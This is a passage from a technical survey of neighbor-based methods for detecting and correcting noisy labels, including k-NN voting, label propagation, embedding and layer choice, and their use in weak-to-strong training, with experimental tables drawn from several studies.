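| Task | Teacher and student | Random weak labels | Most confident | Highest trust | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
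| General mathematics | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo 2 1B, 13B | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Trust filtering performed almost as well as training on true labels in most of these settings, but it fell far short with the OLMo models on chess. The network's training examples for chess also came from the same collection of puzzles.

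These results show that strong students don't always correct a weak teacher's errors by themselves. On the multiple-choice datasets, the OLMo teacher answered about 43% of test questions correctly, while about 93% of the labels that the trust network selected were right. Dropping only 10% of the labels could not have cleaned up the data this much. But the researchers used true labels to decide how many examples to keep. They kept as many as the teacher had answered correctly, up to 2,000.

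Signals that need no true labels did less well than the trust network. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo student on multiple choice, selecting labels by the teacher's confidence gave 75.1% accuracy and selecting them by agreement between two teachers gave 76.7%, while the trust network gave 80.9%. Such signals are still informative. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak labels became more accurate as the researchers required more consistent answers from the weak model. To avoid losing difficult questions, they had the fine-tuned strong model answer the questions this filter discarded and kept its consistent answers.

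The trust network's advantage depends on having enough relevant labels. On chess, its AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.76 with 100 training examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. A network trained on one multiple-choice dataset averaged 0.92 on five others, but one trained on chess scored only 0.56 on multiple choice. The results behind the 0.92 average varied widely. With the Qwen teacher, the AUC was 0.76 on questions about social situations, but at least 0.997 on three of the science datasets. Scores that high may partly reflect contamination or a shortcut in the data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used chess to study why their method works, partly to avoid concerns about contamination.

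The chess experiments suggest that choosing good examples matters more than avoiding wrong labels. The trust network tended to select easier puzzles. Random puzzles of matching difficulty helped the smaller students but not those with 8 or 14 billion parameters, so easier puzzles don't explain the larger students' gains. When the researchers replaced the teacher's moves on the selected puzzles with the dataset's own answers, the largest student scored 43.6%, well above the 39.9% from random puzzles with true labels. So when a filtered student beats one trained on true labels, the selection of examples may explain most of the gain.

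Uzunoğlu and colleagues also reduced the Qwen teacher's 1,024-number hidden state to the 16 directions with the most variance, which held 65% of the total. The AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.87. High-variance directions strongly affect distance, so an answer's neighbors in the teacher's hidden states might help show whether it is right. But a trained network can detect a small signal within those directions that distance would miss. The researchers didn't test neighbors in either the teacher or the student.

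### Other studies that come close

There is little direct evidence on scoring a weak model's labels by their neighbors in the strong model's embedding space. Chan and colleagues used the most similar scoring method, but they found neighbors with a small sentence encoder rather than the strong model. One of their label sources was a 32-billion-parameter judge, eight times the size of the student, which was shown the correct final answer. The student learned to score reasoning steps, and the researchers used it to pick the best of eight answers to each biology question.

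On a type of cell held out from training, 100,000 selected examples gave an F1 of about 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for all 351,000. When a different model wrote the answers, two versions of the selection scored 68.4% and 69.7%, below the 70.6% from the full set. The selection aimed for an equal mix of steps with high and low consensus, so these results don't show that the most consistent labels are best.

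A separate experiment by Chan and colleagues gives clearer support for using neighbors. They first trained only on steps where the supervisors agreed on both the step and its neighbors. Performance on the held-out cells improved when they added steps where the supervisors disagreed on the step but agreed on its neighbors. Training on the added steps alone worked poorly.

Two other studies correct labels instead of scoring them. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) uses k-NN to propose new labels, but measures distance inside the classifier being fine-tuned on the noisy labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) smooths weak labels over the strong model's embeddings and improves accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points, although some of the neighboring labels come from the strong model itself.

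EleutherAI's tests remain the closest match to the original idea, but they cover only one pair of fairly small models. The researchers warn that their negative results may not hold for larger models.

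## Experiments that change the embedding model or the layer

EleutherAI's neighbor filters may have failed because the labeled concepts have too little effect on distance in Llama's activations. The most direct way to test how much the embedding matters is to change it while keeping the labels and the detector the same. Researchers have done this thoroughly for photographs and on a smaller scale for text.

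### One detector, eight embeddings

Zhu and colleagues ran the ranking version of SimiFeat with eight embeddings on the human label errors in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Four came from networks trained on CIFAR images, with either the true labels or no labels. Three came from networks of different depths trained to classify ImageNet, a much larger collection of labeled photographs. The last came from CLIP.

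In the table, "pure" is the percentage of images whose ten nearest neighbors all share their true class. The F1 scores, also in percent, are for finding corrupted labels.

| Embedding | CIFAR-10, pure | CIFAR-10, F1 | CIFAR-100, pure | CIFAR-100, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 with true labels | 99.4 | 98.4 | 0.2 | 60.9 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 with true labels | 18.6 | 60.2 | 89.1 | 92.9 |
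| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 without labels | 69.3 | 83.3 | 2.6 | 68.0 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 without labels | 18.6 | 60.0 | 22.5 | 74.7 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 35.7 | 75.4 | 11.3 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 48.1 | 79.5 | 16.2 | 76.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 45.8 | 78.4 | 15.8 | 76.6 |
| CLIP | 64.1 | 87.5 | 19.9 | 79.2 |
| Flagging every label | – | 28 | – | 57 |

The networks trained on true labels did best on their own datasets, with F1 scores of 98.4 and 92.9. They had learned the true labels of the same images SimiFeat was checking, so this isn't a realistic way to find errors. But the result shows that counting neighbors works very well when an image's class determines which images are close to it, even if 40% of the labels are wrong.

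The same training was much less useful for other classes. The network trained on CIFAR-10's true labels had an F1 score of only 60.9 on CIFAR-100. Flagging labels at random can't score above 57 there, however many are flagged, so the embedding must contain some information about the hundred classes, but the F1 score doesn't show how much. A detector would score 60.9 if it flagged 40% of the labels and 61% of its flags were right, or if it flagged 90% of the labels and missed about 1% of the errors. SimiFeat may well have flagged far too many, because its estimate of the noise rate treats impure neighborhoods as evidence of wrong labels.

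A network trained on the same CIFAR-10 images without labels did better on CIFAR-100, with a score of 68.0. Learning to recognize ten classes encourages a network to ignore differences within each class, and some of those differences may separate the hundred new classes. Similarly, an embedding trained to reflect sentiment could be a poor choice for checking genre labels. The pattern didn't hold in the other direction, where the two networks trained on CIFAR-100 scored almost the same on CIFAR-10.

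Embeddings with purer neighborhoods generally had higher F1 scores. The rank correlation between purity and F1 was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-100. But detection can still work when few neighborhoods are pure. With the ImageNet ResNet-18, only 11% of CIFAR-100 neighborhoods were pure, yet the F1 score was 74.9. The network trained on CIFAR-100 without labels had twice as many pure neighborhoods and about the same score.

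Suppose, for example, that a dataset has 100 classes, 40% of its labels are wrong, and only five of an image's ten neighbors share its true class. On average, three neighbors will have the correct label for the image. The other seven labels can be spread over 99 classes, so the correct label will often still be the most common.

Equally pure neighborhoods can give different F1 scores on different datasets. CLIP's neighborhoods on CIFAR-100 were about as pure as those of the CIFAR-100 networks on CIFAR-10, but CLIP's F1 score was 79 and the networks' was 60. Part of the reason is the noise rate. A detector that catches 90% of wrong labels and flags 10% of correct ones has an F1 score of 88 when 40% of labels are wrong, but 74 when 16% are.

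CLIP was the best of the embeddings that had not been trained on the dataset's true labels. It was trained on captions, and the ImageNet networks were trained on class names, so their training data included names for many of the things in CIFAR photographs. The CIFAR-10 network trained without labels had no such names, but it scored 83.3 on CIFAR-10. An embedding can therefore represent a concept well without being trained on labels for it, at least when the concept is as visible as the difference between a cat and a truck.

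### Brief training on the noisy labels

General-purpose features may be less suitable when the classes look alike. Zhu and colleagues also filtered Clothing1M, a million shopping photographs with noisy labels for the type of clothing. They tried three embeddings for the filter and then trained a ResNet-50 on the remaining images. The embeddings came from an ImageNet ResNet-50, from CLIP, and from the same ImageNet network after a short "warm-up" on 32,000 of the images with their noisy labels.

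The table shows test accuracy in percent at the end of training. Balanced sampling means showing the network equal numbers of images with each label.

| Embedding used by the filter | Images kept | Ordinary sampling | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77% | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| CLIP | 70% | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with warm-up | 77% | 73.4 | 73.4 |

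The warm-up raised the gain due to filtering from 2.4 to 3.9 points with ordinary sampling, and from 1.0 to 2.1 points with balanced sampling. Balancing the classes without filtering gave a gain of 1.7 points, so it provided part of the same benefit.

The warm-up used only about 3% of the images, which may be why these results seem to conflict with the earlier evidence that training on wrong labels damages an embedding. The network had little chance to memorize individual errors, but it could still learn which features distinguish one type of clothing from another. A warm-up would be riskier with a weak model's labels, because the network could also quickly learn the model's systematic mistakes.

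### Matching the embedding to the text

For text, Lang and colleagues kept BERT as the end model and changed only the embedding that the cut statistic used. In one test, they compared ordinary BERT with BioBERT, a version trained on biomedical text. The test used CDR, a set of biomedical abstracts with weak labels for relations between chemicals and diseases.

The other test used IMDb film reviews. Here the alternative was a BERT model fine-tuned on the true labels of another sentiment dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Both tests used the majority vote of the rules as the weak label.

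| Dataset and measure | All weak labels | Selection with ordinary BERT | Selection with the specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts, F1 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.1 |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 78.3 | 81.9 | 87.2 |

Replacing ordinary BERT with BioBERT doubled the gain from selection on biomedical abstracts, though only to about three points. The labels selected using BioBERT or a similar model, PubMedBERT, were also more accurate than those selected using ordinary BERT for four of the five label models. Neither model had been trained on true labels for this task, so pretraining on biomedical text was enough to improve the neighborhoods.

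The improvement on film reviews was larger, but that embedding model had already been trained on true labels for sentiment, the concept the rules were meant to label. The result shows that the cut statistic works much better when distance reflects the concept. It doesn't show that pretraining alone can produce such an embedding. Dang and colleagues similarly found wrong sentiment labels much more easily with a BERT model fine-tuned for the task than with Llama.

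A model already trained on sentiment could also classify the reviews directly or serve as the end model, but Lang and colleagues don't report either comparison. A stronger end model could achieve much the same improvement. In their main experiments, RoBERTa reached 87.0% on the same majority-vote labels without selection.

They also mention that a larger general-purpose model can improve selection while the end model stays the same. This would be their closest test to using a strong model's embedding, but they give no figures for it.

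### Which layer to use

A language model produces a different embedding at each layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the layers of several language models on 32 text tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer, often one near the middle, did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%. The tasks included clustering, which is more relevant to neighbor votes than an ordinary classification test because it depends on distance.

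One explanation is that the last layer becomes too specialized in the model's training task, such as predicting the next word. Results from image models partly support this. A model trained to predict the next patch of an image also did best at an intermediate layer, while four models trained in other ways improved steadily toward the last layer.

A layer also computes several vectors in turn, any of which could serve as an embedding. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to compare these vectors across nine language models and 24 classification tasks. The best vectors usually came from layers 50% to 70% of the way through the model. For eight of the nine models, the best vector came from a layer's second normalization step, which rescales the vector the layer has built up so far before passing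 it to the next part of the layer.

The table shows average accuracy in percent for the largest model in each family.

| Model | Last layer's output | Output at 60% depth | Second normalization step at 60% depth | Best layer and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

For Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, switching to the normalized vector improved accuracy more than moving from the last layer to 60% depth. For Llama 3 8B, it improved accuracy slightly less. The choice of vector could matter even more for neighbor votes, because normalization might reduce the influence of the few coordinates that otherwise dominate distance. But Odonnat and colleagues tested only linear probes, so this hasn't been shown.

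EleutherAI took its activations from layer 16 of Llama's 32, which is close to the best depth in these experiments. In its own comparison, middle layers did slightly better than early or late ones, but no layer was clearly better than layer 16. A poor choice of layer is therefore unlikely to explain its negative results. However, the comparison measured how well the probes predicted the true labels, not how well a student did after training on filtered data.

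The choice of layer seems to matter more when the data differ from the model's pretraining data. Odonnat and colleagues also tested 15 image models on 18 datasets. The gain from choosing the best layer and step was larger on datasets where the models did worse, with a rank correlation of 0.87. For one DINOv2 model, the gain was 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, where the last layer reached 99.0%, and 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a set of simple drawings, where the last layer reached 59.6%.

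This may be why Skean and colleagues found that DINOv2's last layer performed best on ImageNet, whose photographs probably resemble the model's training data. The pattern is inconvenient for weak supervision, because the true labels that could be used to choose a layer are likely to be scarcest on unfamiliar data.

### How many neighbors to count

EleutherAI also varied the number of neighbors, k. On most datasets, the k-NN probe became steadily less accurate as k rose above 50, but on some it gradually improved.

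The decline suggests that neighborhoods of more than 50 points increasingly included points from other classes. It could also mean that a larger vote had little random error left to average out, since a weak model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar inputs.

The cut statistic's best result on TREC also came from a small neighborhood, but results varied enough between training runs that this is only weak evidence for using 5 neighbors. Keeping 40% of the labels worked best for every number of neighbors tested.

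### Combining the words into one vector

Language models compute a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), but a neighbor search needs one vector for the whole text. Odonnat and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens. Lang and colleagues used the vector of a special token that BERT adds to every text.

For labels about the relation between two things named in a sentence, Lang and colleagues also included in the embedding the average vector of the words that name each thing. This gives those words more influence on distance, which should make distance better reflect the relation being labeled. They used this method on SemEval, the dataset with the largest average gain from selection, but SemEval also differed from the other datasets in other ways, and the experiments don't isolate the effect of the extra vectors.

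A prompt might do something similar for sentiment. If each review ended with the question "Did the writer like this film?", a language model's vector for the last token would probably reflect the answer more strongly. The distance between two reviews might then depend more on sentiment, but this would need testing against embeddings of the reviews alone.

### Training an embedding on unlabeled signals

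Some fields don't have a suitable pretrained model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SEI-SHIELD*, trained their own to identify radio transmitters by small hardware imperfections that affect their signals. The method has four steps:

1. Make two altered copies of each unlabeled signal. Train a network to give the copies similar embeddings and to give different signals different ones.
2. Find each signal's 20 nearest neighbors and keep the signal if at least 40% of them have its label. If a label has fewer than 35 signals left, restore those with the highest consistency.
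3. Fit a linear classifier to the embeddings of the signals that remain, and use it to rescue some of the others. A signal returns if the classifier agrees with its label and is confident enough. A lower confidence is sufficient if the signal is also close to the center of its class. Repeat this step three times.
4. Train a new network on the original signals that have passed the filter or returned.

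The first step uses no labels, but it uses knowledge of the problem. The alterations imitate the effects of radio transmission, such as changes in signal strength. The network learns to ignore these effects, so the hardware imperfections should have more influence on distance. Doing the same for sentiment would require changing a review's genre, length and actors without changing the writer's opinion.

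Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 24,000 signals from 16 transmitters and 4,000 signals from four transmitters, after randomly flipping some of the labels. The table shows the final network's accuracy in percent.

| Transmitters and noise rate | No filter | Filter only | Filter and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, no wrong labels | 99.7 | 64.9 | 97.2 |
| 16, 30% wrong | 77.2 | 64.3 | 91.3 |
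| 16, 60% wrong | 41.9 | 48.4 | 55.4 |
| 4, no wrong labels | 98.3 | 92.1 | 97.8 |
| 4, 30% wrong | 77.6 | 91.4 | 93.0 |
| 4, 60% wrong | 40.3 | 83.5 | 78.6 |

With 16 transmitters and 30% noise, the full method did far better than all six alternatives in the study, the best of which reached 77.6%. But the filter alone did badly, reducing accuracy from 99.7% to 64.9% even when every label was correct. With correct labels, the filter drops a signal only if at least 13 of its 20 nearest neighbors come from other transmitters, so many neighborhoods must have been badly mixed.

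The rescue step recovered most of the lost accuracy using the same embedding. Its linear classifier evidently recognized many signals whose neighbors mostly came from other transmitters. This looks like a real case where an embedding represents a concept linearly but the concept has too little effect on distance.

The rescue step can also bring back wrong labels. If the classifier misidentifies a mislabeled signal, its guess may match the wrong label. For a random guess among the wrong transmitters, the chance of a match is one in three with four transmitters but only one in 15 with 16. This may be why rescue reduced accuracy with four transmitters and 60% noise.

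A fixed cut-off also works less well as noise increases. With 60% noise, a correct label matches only 40% of its neighbors' labels on average, even with a perfect embedding, so the filter would drop about 42% of correct labels. A cut-off of 0.2 would keep more of them, but with four transmitters it would also keep about 59% of the wrong labels. In the experiments, accuracy with that cut-off fell to about 37% at 60% noise, compared with over 77% for cut-offs from 0.4 to 0.6.

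These results come from a single random seed, and some are erratic. With four transmitters, the unfiltered network was more accurate at 60% noise than at 50% (40.3% compared with 24.9%). The experiments also flipped labels only at random. In a plot of the embedding, two of the four transmitters overlapped before the researchers used any labels. A real annotator might confuse those two transmitters, and neighboring examples would then be poor evidence of which labels were wrong.

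### Choosing an embedding without true labels

One way to choose an embedding is to compare how often neighbors have the same weak label. Suppose there are two classes, each label flips independently with probability τ, and an example and its neighbor share a true class with probability q. Their weak labels then match with probability

2τ(1 − τ) + q(1 − 2τ)²

Suppose there are two classes and each label is flipped independently with probability 0.2. If neighbors share a true label with probability q, their weak labels match with probability 0.61 when q is 0.8 and 0.64 when q is 0.9. A higher q gives more matches at any noise rate below one half, so the embedding with the most matches has the best neighborhoods, even if the noise rate is unknown. A dataset with thousands of examples should be enough to detect a difference of this size.

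This method can fail completely when the labels come from a weak model. In an embedding from the weak model's own last layer, reviews that the model labels positive will tend to be close together, whether those labels are right or wrong. The neighbors' labels will match almost everywhere, so this embedding would score best in the comparison while exposing very few errors. A strong model's embedding could have the same problem to a lesser degree if it groups inputs by whatever misleads the weak model.

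Embedding quality can also be measured without labels. Skean and colleagues tested several such measures. InfoNCE measures whether slightly altered copies of a text, such as copies with swapped characters, stay closer to each other than to other texts. Curvature measures how sharply the path through the embedding space turns from one token to the next. Across the layers of Pythia 410M, a small language model, both measures were strongly related to average performance on the text tasks. DiME, which also compares altered copies of the same text, had the strongest relation.

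These measures could help rule out a generally poor layer, but they can't show whether an embedding represents a particular concept. They would give an embedding of film reviews the same score whether the labels were for sentiment or genre. The right embedding can depend heavily on the concept. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the best embedding for CIFAR-10 was the worst for CIFAR-100.

True labels for a related task offer more specific guidance, as the sentiment-trained BERT showed, but they are less useful if that task differs in important ways. For example, an embedding that works well on plain reviews may still group sarcastic reviews by their misleading words.

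The safest method is to obtain a few true labels for the task. EleutherAI argues that weak-to-strong training needs such a check anyway, from a source more reliable than ordinary human supervision. For superhuman tasks, that source may be the hardest part to find. Where experts can still judge the answers, checking 100 randomly chosen flags from each embedding would estimate the flags' precision to within about eight percentage points if the true value is 80%. The experts should also check some labels that passed, because a cluster of matching errors would never be flagged.

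## Experiments that correct labels over a neighbor graph

A good embedding shows which labels disagree with their neighbors. The filters in earlier sections drop those labels. Another option is to correct them, either by a vote among the neighbors or by label propagation, which spreads labels along the links of a neighbor graph until each example's new label balances its original label with its neighbors' labels.

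### How label propagation works

Zhu and Ghahramani (2002), in *Learning from labeled and unlabeled data with label propagation*, designed their method for datasets in which only a few examples have labels. Those examples pass their labels to their neighbors, which pass them on in turn, until the labels stop changing. The method holds the given labels fixed, so it can't correct a wrong one. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, let the given labels change too, which makes their version usable with weak labels. It works as follows:

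1. Link similar examples. The weight W_ij of a link is higher when the embeddings of examples i and j are more similar, and it is 0 if neither is among the other's nearest neighbors. No example has a link to itself.
2. Add up the weights of each example's links to get its total, d_i.
3. Normalize each link: S_ij = W_ij / √(d_i × d_j).
4. Write the given labels as a list Y, with +1 for positive and −1 for negative. With more than two classes, use one such list per class.
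5. Start with scores F = Y and repeatedly replace F with αSF + (1 − α)Y, where α is between 0 and 1.
6. When the scores settle, use the sign of each score as the new label.

Normalization limits the influence of examples with many links. Suppose an example has four links, each of weight 1. A link to another example with four links has a normalized weight of 1/4, while a link to an example with 100 links has a normalized weight of 1/20.

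The scores settle because each round shrinks the remaining difference from the final answer by at least the factor α. At that point F equals αSF + (1 − α)Y, and solving for F gives

F = (1 − α)(I − αS)⁻¹Y

The same F minimizes

(α/2) × Σ W_ij (F_i/√d_i − F_j/√d_j)² + (1 − α) × Σ (F_i − Y_i)²

The first sum runs over all pairs of examples, counting each pair twice, and penalizes differences in score between linked examples. The second sum penalizes scores that differ from the given labels. A larger α therefore gives the neighbors more influence.

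### Four linked reviews

In a graph of four film reviews, each review is linked to the other three with a weight of 1. Three reviews are labeled +1 and one is labeled −1. Each weight is 1/3 after normalization, so each round averages the current values of a review's three neighbors and mixes the result with the review's given label.

| Round | Odd review, α = 0.5 | Other three, α = 0.5 | Odd review, α = 0.9 | Other three, α = 0.9 |
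|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 3 | −0.14 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Final | −0.14 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

With α at 0.5, the odd review keeps its negative label, although all its neighbors have the opposite label. Its label flips at α = 0.6 and is still flipped at 0.9.

A k-NN vote would flip the odd review in one round, because it ignores the review's own label. Propagation also draws on evidence from farther away. Its formula expands to

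F = (1 − α)(Y + αSY + α²S²Y + …)

where each further term follows paths one link longer. If every example has the same total link weight, the given label gets a share 1 − α of the influence, the direct neighbors get α(1 − α), and all longer paths together get α². With α at 0.5 these shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. With α at 0.9 they are 10%, 9% and 81%, although some of the longer paths lead back to the example itself.

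### Reaching beyond a mislabeled group

Because propagation uses longer paths, it can correct clustered errors that a vote would miss. Suppose a weak model labels 50 sarcastic negative reviews as positive and labels 450 other negative reviews correctly. Every review has the same number of equally weighted links. Each sarcastic review has 90% of its links to other sarcastic reviews and 10% to the larger group. Their neighborhood label consistency is therefore 0.9, so a vote keeps all 50 wrong labels. Propagation with α = 0.9 also leaves them positive, with a score of 0.10. With α = 0.95, their score falls to −0.22, and all 50 labels become correct.

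But the calculation would be the same if the 50 positive labels were right and the reviews had a few links to a larger negative group. With α at 0.95, propagation would replace 50 correct labels with wrong ones. We can't tell from the graph and the labels which of the two cases applies.

### One round of voting

Repeated voting can also spread errors. Propagation has a safeguard against this because it reuses the given labels in every round. A second vote uses only the results of the first, so any mistake in the first round counts as evidence in the next.

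Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, tried up to ten rounds of label spreading on images with 20% of labels flipped at random. One round corrected most of the errors on two of the three datasets. On the third, which groups the MNIST handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, accuracy fell with too many rounds or neighbors. Each class combines five digits and so forms several clusters, some of which may lie closer to the other class than to the rest of their own. All the paper's later experiments used a single round.

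The goal was to raise *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever subgroup a model handles worst. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, a classifier may do badly on land birds against a sea background because it relies on the background. Two existing methods, RAD and SELF, look for such examples without group labels by collecting the training examples that a classifier gets wrong. They then retrain the last layer with more emphasis on those examples. Wrong labels defeat this strategy because a mislabeled example also looks like a mistake by the classifier.

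Stromberg and colleagues therefore replaced each example's label with the majority label among its neighbors before running either method. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds at four rates of random label flips.

| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| Vote, then RAD | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
| SELF | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
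| Vote, then SELF | 92.7 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 82.4 |

SELF fell far below chance because it retrains on the examples with the highest loss. When labels are noisy, most of those examples are mislabeled, so the model learns to give wrong answers. RAD failed just as badly on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where its worst-group accuracy dropped from 83.9% with clean labels to 0% at 20% noise. Correcting the noisy labels by a vote among neighbors brought it back to 82.3%.

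The gains are very large, but the conditions were close to ideal. The errors were random flips, and the embeddings came from a model that had already learned the same classes from correct labels, so most classes formed tight, separate clusters. Stromberg and colleagues expect the same vote to be worse at correcting subgroup labels, such as the background behind a bird. The model had not learned to distinguish subgroups, so they affect the distances between embeddings less.

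### Rebuilding the graph during training

When no such model is available, a network can learn its features from the noisy data while the graph corrects the labels. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *NGC*, combined propagation with selection in a loop. In each iteration, their method does the following:

1. Build a k-NN graph from the network's current features.
2. Give each image a starting label. Images that passed the previous selection keep their given label, and the others get an average of the network's recent predictions.
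3. Propagate these labels over the graph with α at 0.5.
4. Drop images with low scores, unless the score for the given label is still higher than a uniform guess would give it.
5. For each class, keep only the largest connected group of the remaining images, as TopoFilter does.
6. Train the network on the selected images, pulling the features of images in the same class together.

The last step should improve the next graph. The dropping steps are necessary because some datasets contain images that belong to none of the classes. For example, a photograph of a boat in a collection of animals has no correct label, so propagation can't fix its label.

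The table shows test accuracy (%) for the full method and for versions with one part removed. In the symmetric settings, the noise level is the share of images given a random label, which was sometimes the correct one.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Full NGC | No propagation | No largest-group selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 50% | 57.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent, 40% | 85.0 | 90.6 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
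| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 50% | 37.3 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 80% | 8.8 | 62.7 | 55.6 | 35.2 |

Propagation added an average of 3.4 points in these four settings, while keeping only the largest groups added 13.7. So NGC gains more from choosing which images to leave out than from correcting labels over the graph. Propagation helped most with class-dependent errors and with very heavy noise. The comparison probably understates the value of relabeling in general, because the version without propagation could still use the network's own predictions as labels.

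### Neighbor consistency without a fixed graph

Iscen, Valmadre and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Neighbor Consistency for Noisy Labels*, give three reasons for avoiding an explicit graph over the whole dataset:

- Propagation labels only the examples in its graph. A new input requires a new graph, which makes predictions slow.
- The graph needs fixed features, which a network may have learned from the wrong labels.
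- Alternating between training the features and propagating the labels optimizes the two separately, so nothing directly makes the network's predictions vary smoothly between neighbors.

They instead add a neighbor term to the training loss:

loss = (1 − α) × classification loss + α × neighbor loss

The neighbor loss compares the network's predicted class probabilities for an image with a weighted average of the predictions for its nearest neighbors. The average gives more weight to neighbors with higher cosine similarity and excludes the image itself. The method searches for neighbors only within the current training batch, so it never builds a full graph. The loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. As in propagation, one term rewards agreement with the given label and the other rewards agreement with the neighbors.

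The method relies on the features being less corrupted than the classifier. On CIFAR-10, an α of 0.9 worked best whenever some labels were wrong. At noise levels of 40% and 80%, applying the neighbor loss from the start worked best, before the network could memorize wrong labels. But the features are also poor that early in training. Iscen and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an adequate representation, and they sometimes trained without the neighbor loss first.

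Searching within a batch also limits the method when there are many classes. In a batch of 256 images from 100 equally common classes, an image would share its class with only two or three others on average. Most of its ten nearest neighbors would therefore come from other classes, although the similarity weights would reduce their influence.

The researchers tested the method on two versions of mini-ImageNet, a hundred-class image dataset. One version has uniformly random label errors, and the other contains unsuitable images that a search engine returned for a class name. With 20% random errors, the neighbor loss raised accuracy from 63.4% to 67.8%. Training only on the correctly labeled images gave 70.4%. With 80% random errors, the network learned too little from the data, and the neighbor loss helped only slightly.

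With 40% search-engine errors, the neighbor loss raised accuracy from 63.0% to 64.6%, slightly below the 64.8% from training on the correct images alone. At the other error levels, it did better than training on only the correct images. Iscen and colleagues suggest that images wrongly returned for a class often resemble it and still contain useful information, which a perfect filter would discard. Part of the advantage may have another cause, since the neighbor loss also improved accuracy a little when no labels were wrong.

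The same resemblance makes the errors harder to correct. After training with the neighbor loss, the network gave low confidence to most wrong labels, but it still accepted some wrong ones from the search engine.

### Using the supervisor's habits

A vote chooses a replacement using only the neighbors' labels. If the supervisor tends to make particular mistakes, the wrong label can also help identify the correct one. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this information in a method called Relabeler.

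Relabeler first separates the labels that agree with a k-NN vote from those that don't. It trains a classifier on the labels that agree, then accepts any of the remaining labels that match the classifier's prediction. It retrains and repeats until it can accept no more. For each label still under suspicion, it chooses the class y with the highest value of

P(y | x) × P(given label | x, y)

The first factor is the classifier's probability of class y for input x. The second is the probability that the supervisor would give this label to an input of class y.

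Suppose a photograph has the label "cat", and the classifier gives a probability of 0.50 to deer, 0.45 to dog and 0.05 to cat. Suppose also that the supervisor gives the label "cat" to 2% of such deer, 20% of such dogs and 80% of such cats. Multiplying each probability by the corresponding rate gives 0.01 for deer, 0.09 for dog and 0.04 for cat. Relabeler would choose "dog", while the classifier alone would choose "deer".

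Estimating how the supervisor mislabels examples normally requires examples with both true and weak labels. Relabeler creates substitutes by training a network to reproduce the suspicious labels, applying it to the examples with accepted labels, and treating its outputs as simulated mistakes. However, if a weak model mislabels a whole cluster, the first vote will accept those labels, so they will never reach the suspicious set and Relabeler will learn from them as if they were correct.

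Nguyen and colleagues compared Relabeler with Docta, a tool based on the same neighbor scores as SimiFeat, on labels with instance-dependent errors. The table shows the percentage of labels that were wrong after correction by Relabeler and by Docta's ranking version.

| Dataset | Classes | Docta, from 20% | Relabeler, from 20% | Docta, from 40% | Relabeler, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 11.3 | 6.8 | 29.7 | 14.0 |
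| Clickbait headlines | 2 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32.5 | 20.3 | 47.9 | 34.5 |
| CodeXGLUE (program code) | 2 | 38.9 | 19.9 | 44.7 | 36.4 |

Both methods improved the labels on the first three datasets, and Relabeler left far fewer errors. On CIFAR-100 and CodeXGLUE, neighbor-based relabeling made the labels worse. Relabeler avoided most of that damage but improved the labels only slightly at 20% noise.

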